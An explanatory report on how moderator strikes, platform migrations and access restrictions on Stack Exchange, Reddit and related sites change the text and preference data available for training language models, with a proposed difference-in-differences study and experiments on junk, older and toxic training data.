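Stack Exchange members began building Codidact, a non-profit question-and-answer site, after the company removed Monica Cellio as a moderator in 2019. Wu and colleagues found that some of those who moved used both sites for years and didn't fully leave Stack Exchange until 2023. Some added "moved to Codidact" to their Stack Exchange usernames, which advertised the new site to readers of their answers.

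One participant summed up the result: "Communities don't migrate. Communities fragment." Moderators often moved because their friends did, while many other long-standing members stayed because Stack Exchange had far more people and 17 years of answers. Some contributors went to TopAnswers, a smaller site, or wrote more on their own blogs.

Stack Exchange's licence allowed Codidact to copy the old answers, but Codidact's volunteers lacked the time to import them on a large scale. They also struggled to coordinate across time zones, and some users found the interface dated.

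Fragmentation can reduce preference data even if nobody stops writing. If two experienced bakers answer the same question on one site, their answers form a preference pair once readers vote. If one baker answers on Codidact and the other on Lemmy, each thread may have only one answer and produce no pair. A pretraining corpus could still include both answers.

### Wikis that took their articles with them

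In February 2002, most of the active contributors to the Spanish Wikipedia left to start the Enciclopedia Libre, hosted by the University of Seville, partly because they objected to the possibility of advertising on Wikipedia. Wikipedia's licence let them create a fork, a separate project that starts from a copy of the original's articles. The Spanish Wikipedia, most of which the leavers had built, was quiet for about a year, then attracted new contributors and overtook the fork in 2004.

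Internet Brands bought the travel guide Wikitravel in 2006, and German and Italian editors soon started a fork called Wikivoyage. In 2012, most of the active English-language editors decided to join them, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, took over the combined project, which launched in January 2013. Wikitravel kept its copy of the old guides but lost most of the people who updated them. Unlike Codidact, Wikivoyage had an established host with paid staff, and its editors brought their past work with them.

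After a fork, the same articles exist on two sites. Developers usually remove near-duplicate pages, so a corpus gains mainly from what each community writes afterwards. If developers happen to keep the abandoned site's version, the model learns from older guides. Wikis have no scores, but undone edits in their histories can supply preference pairs, as they did when Askell and colleagues used Wikipedia.

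### r/The_Donald and r/Incels on their own sites

The best measurements of a whole community moving come from two forums that Reddit sanctioned. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who blamed their looks for their lack of a partner, in November 2017. In February 2020, it stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting. Leaders of both forums set up their own websites, incels.co and thedonald.win, and urged members to follow. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) compared the 120 days before each sanction with the 120 days after.

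| | r/The_Donald, then thedonald.win | r/Incels, then incels.co |
|---|---|---|
| People who posted or commented | 80,002, then 38,510 | 18,088, then 2,270 |
| Posts and comments | 2.95 million, then 2.67 million | 358,000, then 411,000 |
| Average per person | 37, then 69 | 20, then 181 |

The researchers concluded that the sanctions sharply reduced activity, which seems to conflict with the second row. They fitted one straight line to the daily figures before the move and another to those after it, leaving out the 15 days on either side. They then measured the gap between the lines on the day of the sanction. For daily posts, the gap was 55% of the average before the move for r/The_Donald and 73% for r/Incels. But activity on thedonald.win then grew, perhaps partly because of the protests after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020. r/Incels had been growing before its ban, so the line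 before the ban ended well above the average for that period.

For training data, the total amount of text matters more than the size of the sudden drop. A developer who copied both old forums and both new sites would have found about as much text after the moves as before, but written by far fewer people.

The people who moved had been unusually active. The researchers matched 8,651 usernames between r/The_Donald and thedonald.win. These users had averaged 127 posts and comments each on Reddit, compared with 37 across all the forum's users. After the move, the typical matched user posted a little over half as much as before. The most active 25% posted about a quarter as much as before, while the least active 25% posted twice as much. Some of this pattern would appear without any migration, because people who post unusually often in one period tend to post less in the next.

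In the 2015 Reddit dispute, by contrast, people who left for a rival had been less active than those who tried one but kept using Reddit. One likely reason is that most members could stay in their old communities in 2015, while these two forums had closed to their members. When a community closes, its most committed members have the most reason to move.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues took posts that mentioned each forum's favourite targets, such as Democrats or feminism, and measured the share that a classifier scored above 0.8 for severe toxicity. After the move, this share rose on thedonald.win by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier average, and then declined slowly. It did not change significantly on incels.co. Members of both communities also mentioned these targets less often after moving, so the rise on thedonald.win was within a smaller share of its posts.

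*Exploring Left-Wing Extremism on the Decentralized Web* (2025) found that activity and toxicity both rose on Lemmygrad, a far-left Lemmy server, after an influx of users from another platform. New users would normally raise activity, so this doesn't contradict the fall in users in the other two communities.

All three cases involve political extremes, and Reddit forced the first two moves. Members who leave over moderators' tools have no obvious reason to become more hostile. The self-selection probably applies to them more than the hostility does, since a new site tends to attract the people who care most about the subject or the dispute.

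### Which new sites a developer can use

A website's owner can use a plain text file called robots.txt to tell particular crawlers, or all of them, which parts of the site not to fetch. A compliant crawler reads this file first and skips those pages.

The file does not physically stop crawlers. One of Codidact's users told Wu and colleagues that it can "block the ethical crawlers" but does nothing about unethical companies, and the researchers note that more and more crawlers ignore such files. A crawler can also use a false name. The file also has no effect on copies made before the owner added a restriction.

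On Lemmy, the exchange of posts between servers weakens robots.txt further. In an invented example, the baking forum moves to a Lemmy server:

1. The server's owner uses robots.txt to exclude an AI company's crawler.
2. A member of a second server subscribes to the baking forum, so that server receives copies of its new threads.
3. The second server's owner has set no such restriction.
4. The crawler obeys both files and still collects the sourdough thread from the second server.

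No single owner could sell a licence covering all of Lemmy the way Reddit sold one for its archive. A developer that wanted permission would have to ask hundreds of server owners, and perhaps the writers too.

| Destination | Access to the text | Ratings | Likely use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemmy | Public pages, with rules set by each server | Upvotes and downvotes | Little for pretraining, but possibly a modest preference dataset |
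| Codidact | Public pages, with limits in robots.txt | Upvotes and downvotes | A small amount of specialist text |
| Wikivoyage | Free downloads under an open licence | None, though editors undo bad edits | Travel articles and some pairs from edits |
| Discord | Usually only after joining a server | Emoji reactions | Little, unless Discord or a member supplies it |
| thedonald.win | Public pages, which researchers crawled | Upvotes and downvotes | Little, because toxicity filters would reject much of it |

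The thousands of people from r/malefashionadvice who reportedly moved to Discord may therefore have put their new advice out of reach of ordinary crawlers, even if they wrote as much as before. A developer that copied only the public web would lose as much as if these people had stopped writing.

### The Stack Exchange data dump

The owners of the old sites have also restricted access. *The data dump diversion*, an essay by a former employee, quotes a recently dismissed database administrator as saying that on March 28, 2023, Stack Exchange disabled the program that uploaded its quarterly data dump to the Internet Archive. Most of the company's developers did not know until a member asked in June why the latest files were missing.

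The chief technology officer said the company had paused the dump until it could add safeguards to stop AI developers from misusing the data. After protests from members, and reportedly from its own engineers, the company resumed the uploads that month. The pause began before the strike over AI-written answers, but members discovered it two days into the strike, and it became another grievance.

Members objected because they had contributed under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA. It lets anyone share and adapt the text, even for profit, if they credit the authors, use the same licence for anything derived from it, and add no other restrictions. One contributor told Wu and colleagues that many members accepted that the company needed to make money, but not that it should withhold data from researchers. Projects that provide offline copies to prisoners and to people in Antarctica also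 needed the data dump.

In 2024 the company moved the dump to its own site and began requiring members to log in and agree that they are not downloading the files to train a large language model. Anyone who breaks this agreement can lose access to future dumps. But the text is still under the open licence, so members who have downloaded it can share it with others.

Members have also been sharing older dumps through BitTorrent, in which people download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so removing the file from one website doesn't stop the sharing. The essay points out that the 2023 pause came too late to affect ChatGPT, whose knowledge then ended in September 2021. It adds that AI companies could still have copied the site page by page. The conditions are therefore most likely to restrain researchers and small developers who intend to follow them.

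### Reddit's restrictions, 2023 to 2027

Reddit's 2023 API terms limited free use to 100 queries a minute for registered programs and 10 for others. If every query returned 100 items, a registered program would need about five years to fetch today's 27 billion posts and comments once. At the paid rate of $0.24 per 1,000 queries, the same job would cost about $65,000. A large AI developer could therefore easily afford the prices that led the Apollo app to close. Reddit's terms also forbid training on the data without permission, which is a more serious obstacle.

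On July 5, 2023, Reddit also restricted adult content in the API, according to Waltenberger and colleagues. At the time, some moderators were labelling ordinary communities as adult in protest, so programs that relied on the API may have missed those communities too.

Reddit announced much tighter restrictions in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping*, gives most of the dates:

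- **October 31, 2026:** Reddit stops accepting new requests for API access.
- **November 13, 2026:** It ends its RSS feeds, which list new posts in a standard format that other programs can read. Moderators can receive alerts through Discord instead, but other users get no replacement.
- **January 12, 2027:** It starts cutting off apps that have not registered to move to its own developer platform.
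- **March 2027:** Public API access ends.

Reddit has set aside $1 million to pay developers $1,000 for each qualifying app they move, enough for 1,000 of the more than 14,000 registered apps. It is also closing Old Reddit to everyone except moderators and people who used it in the previous six months.

Reddit blames scrapers for the end of its RSS feeds. Downes (2026), writing on the day of the shutdown in *Reddit Blamed Scrapers for Killing RSS*, calls this "almost certainly not the real reason" and points to advertising revenue. The two motives are compatible, and Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, gave both when he announced a larger change on October 29, that Reddit would become a "primarily logged-in" service.

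Fischer reports that the first tests will take place outside the United States before the end of 2026. People without an account will still see the homepage and any post they reach through a search engine or a shared link. *AI Is Forcing Reddit To Get Way Worse* (Gach, 2026) describes a stricter "logged-in only experience" that would reach all users from 2027. Reddit told Fischer it had not yet decided how much logged-out visitors would see, so either account could be closer to the final rules.

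For training data, this would mainly widen the gap in access between developers with and without a licence. Reddit says it will keep licensing its content, and that most unauthorised scraping happens on pages open to logged-out visitors. Google and OpenAI could therefore keep receiving new posts while independent researchers lost the means to check how those posts had changed.

The new policy could also change who votes, even if no moderator leaves. *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that nearly 59% of Reddit's daily visitors were logged out in the third quarter of 2026. Logged-out visitors cannot vote, but if one in ten of them opened an account and came back as often as before, they would make up about 13% of daily logged-in users. They might vote less than existing members, but a preference dataset built from later votes could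 still reflect the tastes of more casual users.

### Deleting and overwriting old posts

Some members try to remove their past writing when they leave. Waltenberger and colleagues report that many users of the threatened Reddit apps deleted or abandoned their accounts during the June 2023 protests, though activity mostly recovered for a while before the apps closed. Other users ran programs that replaced their old comments with a protest message, because they feared that Reddit might keep or restore deleted comments.

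These methods have different effects on a later snapshot. Suppose the person who wrote the 48-point sourdough reply leaves in protest. The other surviving reply, "Mine did that, I binned it", still has 6 points.

| What the author does | The reply in a later snapshot | The preference pair |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes only the account | The text stays, without a username | Unchanged, but SHP's rules would exclude it |
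| Deletes the reply | A placeholder | None |
| Replaces the text with a protest message | The message, still with 48 points | The message is labelled as better |

Overwriting comments does the most damage because Reddit keeps a comment's score when its author edits it. If an author replaced a high-scoring answer about sourdough with a complaint about API prices, a developer that paired it with a lower-scoring answer would train a model to prefer the complaint. Thousands of identical messages would be easy to find and remove, but varied or random wording would be harder to catch.

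On Stack Exchange, other members can undo such edits. When Stack Overflow announced its partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, some members tried to delete or deface their popular answers in protest. Volunteer moderators restored the answers and suspended some of them. The site's edit history preserves the earlier text, and the licence does not let authors withdraw permission for text they have already published.

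Deleting or overwriting comments does not change existing copies. When Reddit bans a community, it removes all its past posts from the site, but Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could still collect 340,650 comments from r/Incels because Pushshift had copied them before the ban. If a protester overwrites ten years of comments, a developer that first copies them afterward may get the overwritten text, while a developer with an older archive still has the originals.

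## Separating the effect of a dispute from the effect of chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, about six months before the Reddit blackout and the Stack Exchange strike. Comparing either site before and after June 2023 therefore measures the combined effect of the dispute and the spread of chatbots. Chatbots also helped cause the Stack Exchange strike, which grew out of an argument over AI-written answers, although Wu and colleagues traced members' distrust of the company back to 2019.

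*LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) compares equal periods before and after ChatGPT's release and reports that answers on Stack Overflow fell 22%, from 543,533 to 425,391. The site was already shrinking, so some of that fall would have happened without ChatGPT, but the count alone cannot show how much.

Some members may also object to training AI at all. *Good Question!* (2026) cites research that found contributors to the photo site Unsplash uploaded less and left at higher rates after their pictures appeared in an AI training dataset. A programmer who stopped answering questions in 2023 might have had the same objection, been angry about how moderators were treated, or had fewer questions to answer.

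### Stack Overflow's question count

KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, gives monthly figures from Stack Exchange's public Data Explorer.

| Month | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT came out | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
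| September 2026 | 969 |

The count fell 47% in the eight and a half years before ChatGPT and 84% in the two years after. A nine-week strike cannot explain such a large and long decline, but the decline is steep enough that it could easily hide the strike's effect.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* also dates the start of the decline to about 2014. The Chinese technology site Huxiu, in *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), partly blames strict moderation and says members closed or downvoted nearly half of new users' questions. If so, ordinary moderation had been driving people away for years, and some newcomers may have found the site more welcoming during the strike.

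#### How deletions change the count

The Data Explorer counts only questions that nobody has deleted, so the figure for a month keeps falling after the month ends. For July 2026, the news site PPC Land first reported 1,442 questions. Huxiu reported 1,304 in mid-August, and by late October the figure was 1,175, nearly a fifth below the first report. Older months have had more time to lose questions, so KIberblick concludes that the real decline is probably steeper than the table shows.

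Deletions could also mislead someone studying the strike. Suppose people ask 1,000 questions in May and 1,000 in June. Members delete 200 of the May questions but, with moderators on strike, only 100 of the June ones. A count in early July would show a false rise from 800 to 900. If the moderators deleted another 100 of the June questions in August, later counts would show no rise.

#### The company's reply

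Stack Overflow responded to its critics on October 29, 2026, in a post titled "The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated", which Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes at length. The senior vice president of community argued that critics had mistaken "a change in how people access knowledge" for the loss of the knowledge itself. In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of developers said they visited the site less often for simple questions, but developers also reported asking more advanced questions and using the site to check AI-written answers. The company added that AI developers use its content to train and improve their models.

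The quoted reply defends the value of the existing archive and the company's other products, but it does not dispute the question count or address whether people are still adding to the archive. The company also sells access to its content, so it has an interest in presenting that content as essential.

### How difference-in-differences works

Researchers often use difference-in-differences to separate the effect of an event from changes that would have happened anyway. They measure the change in the affected group, then subtract the change over the same period in a similar unaffected group. If chatbots were good at programming but useless for gardening, for example, researchers could estimate the effect of chatbots on a programming forum by subtracting the change in a similar gardening forum.

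| Site | Posts a week before chatbots | Posts a week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 1,000 | 700 | −30% |
| Gardening | 500 | 450 | −10% |

If the programming site had followed the gardening site's trend, it would have had 900 posts a week. It had 700, and that 22% shortfall is the method's estimate of the chatbots' effect.

The 22% estimate is right only if both sites would have changed by the same percentage without chatbots, an assumption called parallel trends. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened, but they can check whether the sites moved together before chatbots arrived. The method also needs a comparison site that chatbots did not affect. If the gardeners would have kept writing 500 posts a week without chatbots, the true effect on programming was 30%, and the estimate is too low. If the programming site's moderators went on strike in the same weeks,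 the 22% would include the effect of the strike.

### A 25% fall before the strike

The best-known estimate for Stack Overflow comes from del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. They compared the site with four others where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. Two were mathematics sites, because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. The others were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. They fitted this equation to weekly data:

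log(posts on site *p* in week *t*) = α_p + λ_t + β × treated + error

Here α_p is the site's usual level, λ_t is the effect of anything that happened to all the sites that week, and "treated" is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β was −0.163, and e^−0.163 is about 0.85, so Stack Overflow had on average about 15% fewer posts than expected over the six months after the release. Given the standard error, the drop could be anywhere from about 5% to 24%. The gap widened as people took up ChatGPT, and levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023.

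The data for the 25% estimate stop at the end of May 2023, a few days before the strike, so the strike could not have biased it. The moderators' response to ChatGPT may have, however. Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers five days after ChatGPT's release, and the company later suspected that wrongful suspensions were driving people away. If so, the estimate includes some people whom moderators drove away as well as people who preferred to ask a chatbot.

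Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found no detectable change in the upvotes and downvotes that posts received in their first five weeks. This is mildly reassuring for preference data, although averages can stay the same while the people voting change. The mix of writers did change. Compared with the other sites, posts by first-time users fell 8%, posts by people with 1 to 100 earlier posts fell about 22%, and posts by those with more than 100 fell 15%. In a before-and-after study of the strike, the continuation of this shift could easily look like an effect of the dispute.

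Researchers disagree about the effect on new users. Burtch, Lee and Chen, whose work del Rio-Chanona and colleagues discuss, estimated a similar overall fall of roughly 20% within 15 weeks but found a sharp drop in posts by new users. They adjusted for seasonal patterns rather than comparing the site with other question-and-answer sites.

Extending the main study past May 2023 would bring in the strike, which could also have affected three of the four comparison sites because they, like Stack Overflow, belong to the Stack Exchange network. If the strike had cut posting by 5% on every Stack Exchange site, comparing Stack Overflow with those three would have hidden the effect. If it had cut posting by 10% on Stack Overflow and 2% on the others, a drop of about 8% would have looked like an effect of ChatGPT. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues decided against an extension for a different reason.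 By then, better chatbots had come into use in Russia and China and for mathematics, so they were affecting the comparison sites too.

### Longer and harder questions

The questions were also changing before the strike. Helic and Santos (2025), in *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet*, studied about six million posts from May 31, 2021, to May 28, 2023. They used the first year as a control for the second to account for seasonal changes such as holidays. They also trained a model on questions labelled with three levels of difficulty, then used it to rate the rest.

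Posts fell 17% from the first year to the second, but questions and answers grew longer and questions became harder. Six months after ChatGPT's release, the estimated effect on question length was 6% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely lengths vary. If lengths followed a bell curve, this effect would move a typical question from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The effect on the length of Python code was 21% of a standard deviation.

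This study ends eight days before the strike, so the strike did not cause these changes. The changes are consistent with the company's claim that developers now bring it harder problems. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, describes a similar shift towards specialised topics within four months of ChatGPT's release.

Answers also changed after the release. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) separates users who mainly ask questions from those who mainly answer them. Answers by the first group became more like AI-generated ones, and questioners accepted a smaller share of them. Answers by the second group barely changed in this respect. Some recipes for preference pairs count acceptance as at least one vote, so chatbots could change the labels without any change in moderation.

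### Which members left

Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland studied departures among 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months for the working paper *When Effort Stops Signalling*, according to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026). Less established users tended to leave first, but after generative AI became widely available, high-reputation users left at an accelerating rate and steadily closed the gap. Ching attributes this to AI making expert and amateur answers look alike, so experts get less recognition for their effort.

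InfrastructureNews does not give the dates of Ching's 17-month period. To end before June 2023, it would have to start by January 2022. If it started any later, it includes at least part of the strike, in which long-standing members deliberately stopped posting. Some of them would then look like experts who had given up because of AI. The strike is a more serious problem for this study than for a count of all posts, because high-reputation members were among the most likely to join it.

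The gap may also have closed because the least committed newcomers leave quickly. Those who remain are more attached to the site, so departures in that group would tend to slow down with or without AI.

Junlei Du and four colleagues at Beijing Normal University found almost the opposite pattern in seven Stack Exchange communities, according to SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026). The core of regular members barely changed, but newcomers became less likely to stay. On sites whose questions AI handles well, the share of new members still active a year later fell by almost half after ChatGPT came out.

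The strike could also affect this result. Everyone who arrived between ChatGPT's launch and June 5, 2023, had the whole strike in their first year, while people who had arrived by early June 2022 completed their first year before it began. Comparing sites by how well AI answers their questions removes this problem only if the strike disrupted all of them equally, and it seems to have affected Stack Overflow and Mathematics very differently.

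### AI vocabulary on 170 sites

Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, uses data that include the strike but tries to exclude its effect from the result. Liu searched 3.8 million answers posted between January 2019 and March 2024 for 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "furthermore". The answers came from 170 sites, not including Stack Overflow. From the second quarter of 2023, the share of answers containing these words was about 14% above its earlier trend.

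The increase varied widely between sites. Liu ranked the sites by how often people edited pre-ChatGPT answers within 30 days of posting. The words rose about 29% compared with ordinary words of similar frequency on the least edited third of sites, but did not rise on the most edited third. The pattern followed authors' edits to their own answers much more than edits by others, so it is not good evidence that other members' checking kept AI text out.

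Liu's equation includes a term for each month, which controls for anything that affected all the sites equally, including any shared effect of the strike, but not for differences in how many moderators stopped work on each site. If sites with few edits also had more strikers, the strike could explain some of the difference between sites while it lasted. But the pattern appeared in the first half of 2023 and continued into 2024, so the strike cannot account for most of it.

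### A test for the effect of a dispute

The same approach could measure the strike if researchers ranked sites by the share of moderators who took part. There seems to be no published study that does this for votes and preference data. A reasonable design would be:

1. **Choose the communities.** Record the share of moderators on each Stack Exchange site who signed the strike letter. Compare sites with many signers to sites with few, matching them on subject, size and how often authors edit their answers, so that chatbots should affect both groups about equally.
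2. **Choose the dates.** Compare February to May 2023 with the strike, June 5 to August 7, and then with the following months. ChatGPT was available throughout.
3. **Add placebo dates.** Repeat the analysis as if the strike had begun in June 2022 and again as if it had begun in mid-March 2023. A large "effect" on either date would mean that the method is picking up something else.
4. **Split votes and removals by week.** Count closures and deletions per new post, and upvotes and downvotes per answer. For votes, give each answer the same number of weeks to collect them.
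5. **Train two preference models.** Use equal numbers of pairs from before and after June 5, with the same labelling rule and mix of subjects, and test both models on unused pairs from both periods.

The end of the strike is especially useful for separating the two effects. If the strike reduced moderation, closures and deletions should fall in June and recover after August 7, most of all on the sites with many strikers. Chatbots remained available throughout the nine-week strike, so they are unlikely to produce that pattern.

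Researchers can also use unaffected communities as placebos, checking whether activity there changed by as much. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020) reports that posting in r/TheRedPill fell 52% after Reddit quarantined it, a much larger fall than in comparable subreddits. Posting in r/The_Donald rose about 4% after its quarantine, but this was within the range of changes in the comparable subreddits, so it is not evidence of an effect. *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021) describes a comparison with two separate control groups, which makes the result less dependent on the choice of any one group.

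Researchers could separate a change of raters from a change in the text by using answers written before ChatGPT. They could label each pair of answers twice, once with votes cast from February to May 2023 and once with votes cast during the strike. If they excluded answers edited in between, the text would be the same both times. Any difference in the labels would then come from the voters, although the scores they saw could still influence them.

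The design has two weaknesses that more data would not fix. The volunteers switched off SmokeDetector for the whole network, so sites without strikers lost it too, and the comparison would miss that part of the strike's effect. Moderators also chose whether to strike. If those facing the worst problems with AI-written answers were the most likely to join, the matched sites would still differ in how severe those problems were.

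A Reddit version could compare subreddits that joined the 2023 blackout with similar ones that stayed open. *Good Question!* cites Burtch and colleagues' finding that Reddit's programming communities had no drop comparable to Stack Overflow's after ChatGPT's release, so chatbots may distort the comparison less there. The closure of the apps would distort it more than chatbots would, because it affected members of both groups within weeks of the blackout.

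#### Reading the results

Suppose the two preference models had these accuracies on new pairs:

| Model trained on pairs from | Many strikers: tested on pairs before June 5 | Many strikers: tested on pairs after June 5 | Few strikers: tested on pairs before June 5 | Few strikers: tested on pairs after June 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before June 5 | 72% | 66% | 72% | 69% |
| After June 5 | 68% | 70% | 71% | 70% |

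The model trained on the same period as the test leads by 4 percentage points each time on the sites with many strikers, but by only 1 point on the sites with few. That 1 point reflects a small change across all the sites, perhaps caused by chatbots or new subjects. Subtracting it leaves 3 points as the estimate of the strike's effect. Researchers would need to train each model several times to check that such a small gap was not due to chance.

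Other results would point to other causes:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Fewer deletions on the sites with many strikers, but the same votes and model accuracy | The strike changed which posts stayed up, with little effect on what the ratings reward |
| Both models do worse on the later pairs, and neither does better on its own period | The later labels are noisier, perhaps because fewer people voted |
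| Each model does better on its own period, by the same amount on all sites | Chatbots or another network-wide change altered the ratings |
| The placebo dates give gaps as large as the real date | Ordinary change over time explains the result |
| No gap on any site | The strike had no effect on the labels, or too small an effect to detect |

The sample would be modest. Liu's 170 sites together averaged about 61,000 answers a month, so nine weeks would supply roughly 125,000, and questions with only one answer would produce no pair. Stack Overflow had many more answers, but there is no other site of its size to compare it with.

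### Data that researchers can no longer get

Public copies of the archive are available from the start of the strike and from after it ended. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used one that runs to early June 2023, and Liu used one from that September. Comparing the two would show which older posts disappeared in between, but it would miss a post that someone wrote in June and a moderator deleted in August, because that post is in neither copy.

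The site numbers each new post, so a deleted post leaves a gap. Liu used the share of missing numbers as a rough measure of deletions, but a gap does not show what the post contained, who deleted it or why. The text of deleted posts, the flags that readers raised, the names of voters and the drafts behind the company's estimate of AI-written answers are all private.

Reddit's records are worse for this purpose. Its public data show a post's score when someone copied it but not the date of each vote, so researchers can reconstruct weekly voting only if an archive recorded the same post's score repeatedly. Subreddits that went private also left gaps in the data during the weeks of the dispute.

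Comparison groups that chatbots have barely affected have become scarce too. In Stack Overflow's annual survey, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to the company's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). A new dispute on Stack Overflow would also produce very little data. Even if a quarter of the 969 questions posted in September 2026 each yielded a preference pair, the site would need more than a century at that rate to match the 385,563 pairs in the SHP dataset.

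## What altered community data does to a trained model

No published study appears to have traced the effects of a moderator exodus through to a trained model. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately changed a model's training text or preference labels and measured the result. Each experiment covers only one step between moderators leaving and a model changing, and most alter the data far more than a dispute on one site would. They can still show which kinds of change affect a model and roughly how much of each is needed.

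### Training on popular, low-effort posts

A forum without active moderators may fill up with short, crowd-pleasing comments, like the joke about the baker's dozen in the invented history thread. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested roughly this kind of text in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They further trained four language models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on posts from X. The "junk" posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens. Every model then got the same brief training in following instructions.

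The table shows the results for the largest model, Meta's Llama 3 8B. One test consists of school science questions, which the model answers after writing out its reasoning. The other requires finding and combining information in long texts.

| Share of junk in the extra training | Science questions | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 |
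| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 |

Without training on either set of posts, the model scored 77.2 and 93.9, so even the control posts did some harm. A junk share of 20% made almost no further difference. In a second sorting, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini picked out superficial or sensational posts. Training on those alone lowered the science score from 76.6 to 67.7, but mixing in 20% of better posts removed the loss.

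Popularity mattered separately from length. When the researchers sorted posts by engagement alone, training on the popular posts left the science score 16.6 points lower than training on the ignored ones. Sorting by length alone gave a gap of 10.0 points. The popularity result seems to conflict with the success of the DataComp-LM classifier, which learned from highly upvoted answers on r/explainlikeimfive. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that users on that forum vote on answers that moderators have already screened.

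More training repaired only part of the damage. Xing and colleagues then trained the junk-trained model on 50,000 instruction-following examples, which had 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, but the model still scored 17.3 points below the original on the science questions.

A moderator exodus would probably do much less harm than the junk posts did in this experiment. The experiment compared extremes, since the junk posts were in the top 3% for engagement and the control posts had none. The posts were also the last ordinary text the models trained on, whereas a developer would normally mix forum threads with a lot of other material.

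### Older text and missing sources

A developer who distrusts recent forum data can keep using an old copy, though this has drawbacks. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), researchers trained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters, changing one feature of the data at a time. Four learned from versions of the same web corpus that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. The researchers then trained each of these four further on particular tasks and tested it on material from different years.

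Performance fell by about 0.4 points for every year between the pretraining text and the test, even when the later training used examples from the test's year. The loss was steeper when the test was newer than the text, but it also occurred when the test was older. A much smaller model, with 20 million parameters, showed almost no effect. Larger models may therefore be more sensitive to the date of their text, which is a reason not to assume that today's much bigger models would be unaffected by the changes in these experiments.

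Longpre and colleagues also removed one type of source at a time from the Pile, a collection of 22 datasets, and tested the models on 27 sets of questions.

| Source removed | Share of the text | Change in average performance |
|---|---|---|
| Social | About 1% | +0.4% |
| Wikipedia | About 2% | −0.3% |
| Books | About 7% | −2.7% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | About 7% | −1.4% |
| Common Crawl | About 27% | −4.8% |

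Removing the social text made some types of question harder and others easier, by up to 3.7% in either direction, so the overall change looks like noise. Pages linked from Reddit mattered more, which fits the earlier evidence that a community can have more influence by selecting pages than by writing them.

More recently, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, removed from the FineWeb-Edu corpus every site whose owners were blocking AI crawlers by January 2025, which made up 8% of the tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the rest averaged 42.8% on ten general tests, against 42.5% for a model trained on everything. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6%. The model trained without the news sites did just as well on questions about current affairs, apparently because other sites had repeated the same facts.

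These experiments show the effect of missing text. When moderators leave, the text may instead remain but decline in quality, and confident wrong answers in it can do harm that missing answers cannot.

### Toxic text can make later correction easier

More abuse in the training text doesn't necessarily make a chatbot more abusive. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model of about one billion parameters, on ordinary web text plus posts from 4chan, a notoriously unmoderated forum. They kept the amount of ordinary text constant and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training each version twice.

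They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. They prompted the models to give respectful answers, trained them on preference pairs, and used steering, which finds a pattern in a model's internal numbers that goes with toxic text and pushes those numbers the other way as the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for the models' responses to one set of prompts.

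| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference pairs | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it before correction, but less toxic afterward. Its internal representations also separated toxic from harmless text more cleanly, which the researchers think gave the corrections a clearer target. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again.

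Longpre and colleagues found that removing toxic pages from training data made their models less likely to write abuse, but also worse at recognising it and usually slightly worse at answering unrelated questions.

Insults left up after moderators leave might therefore do little harm to the pretraining corpus, provided that the developer corrects the model afterwards. The result probably doesn't extend to the unsafe recipes on r/canning. Developers know they don't want insults and can measure them automatically, but a recipe that risks botulism looks much like a safe one, so a developer may never learn that the model needs correcting.

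### A growing share of AI-written text

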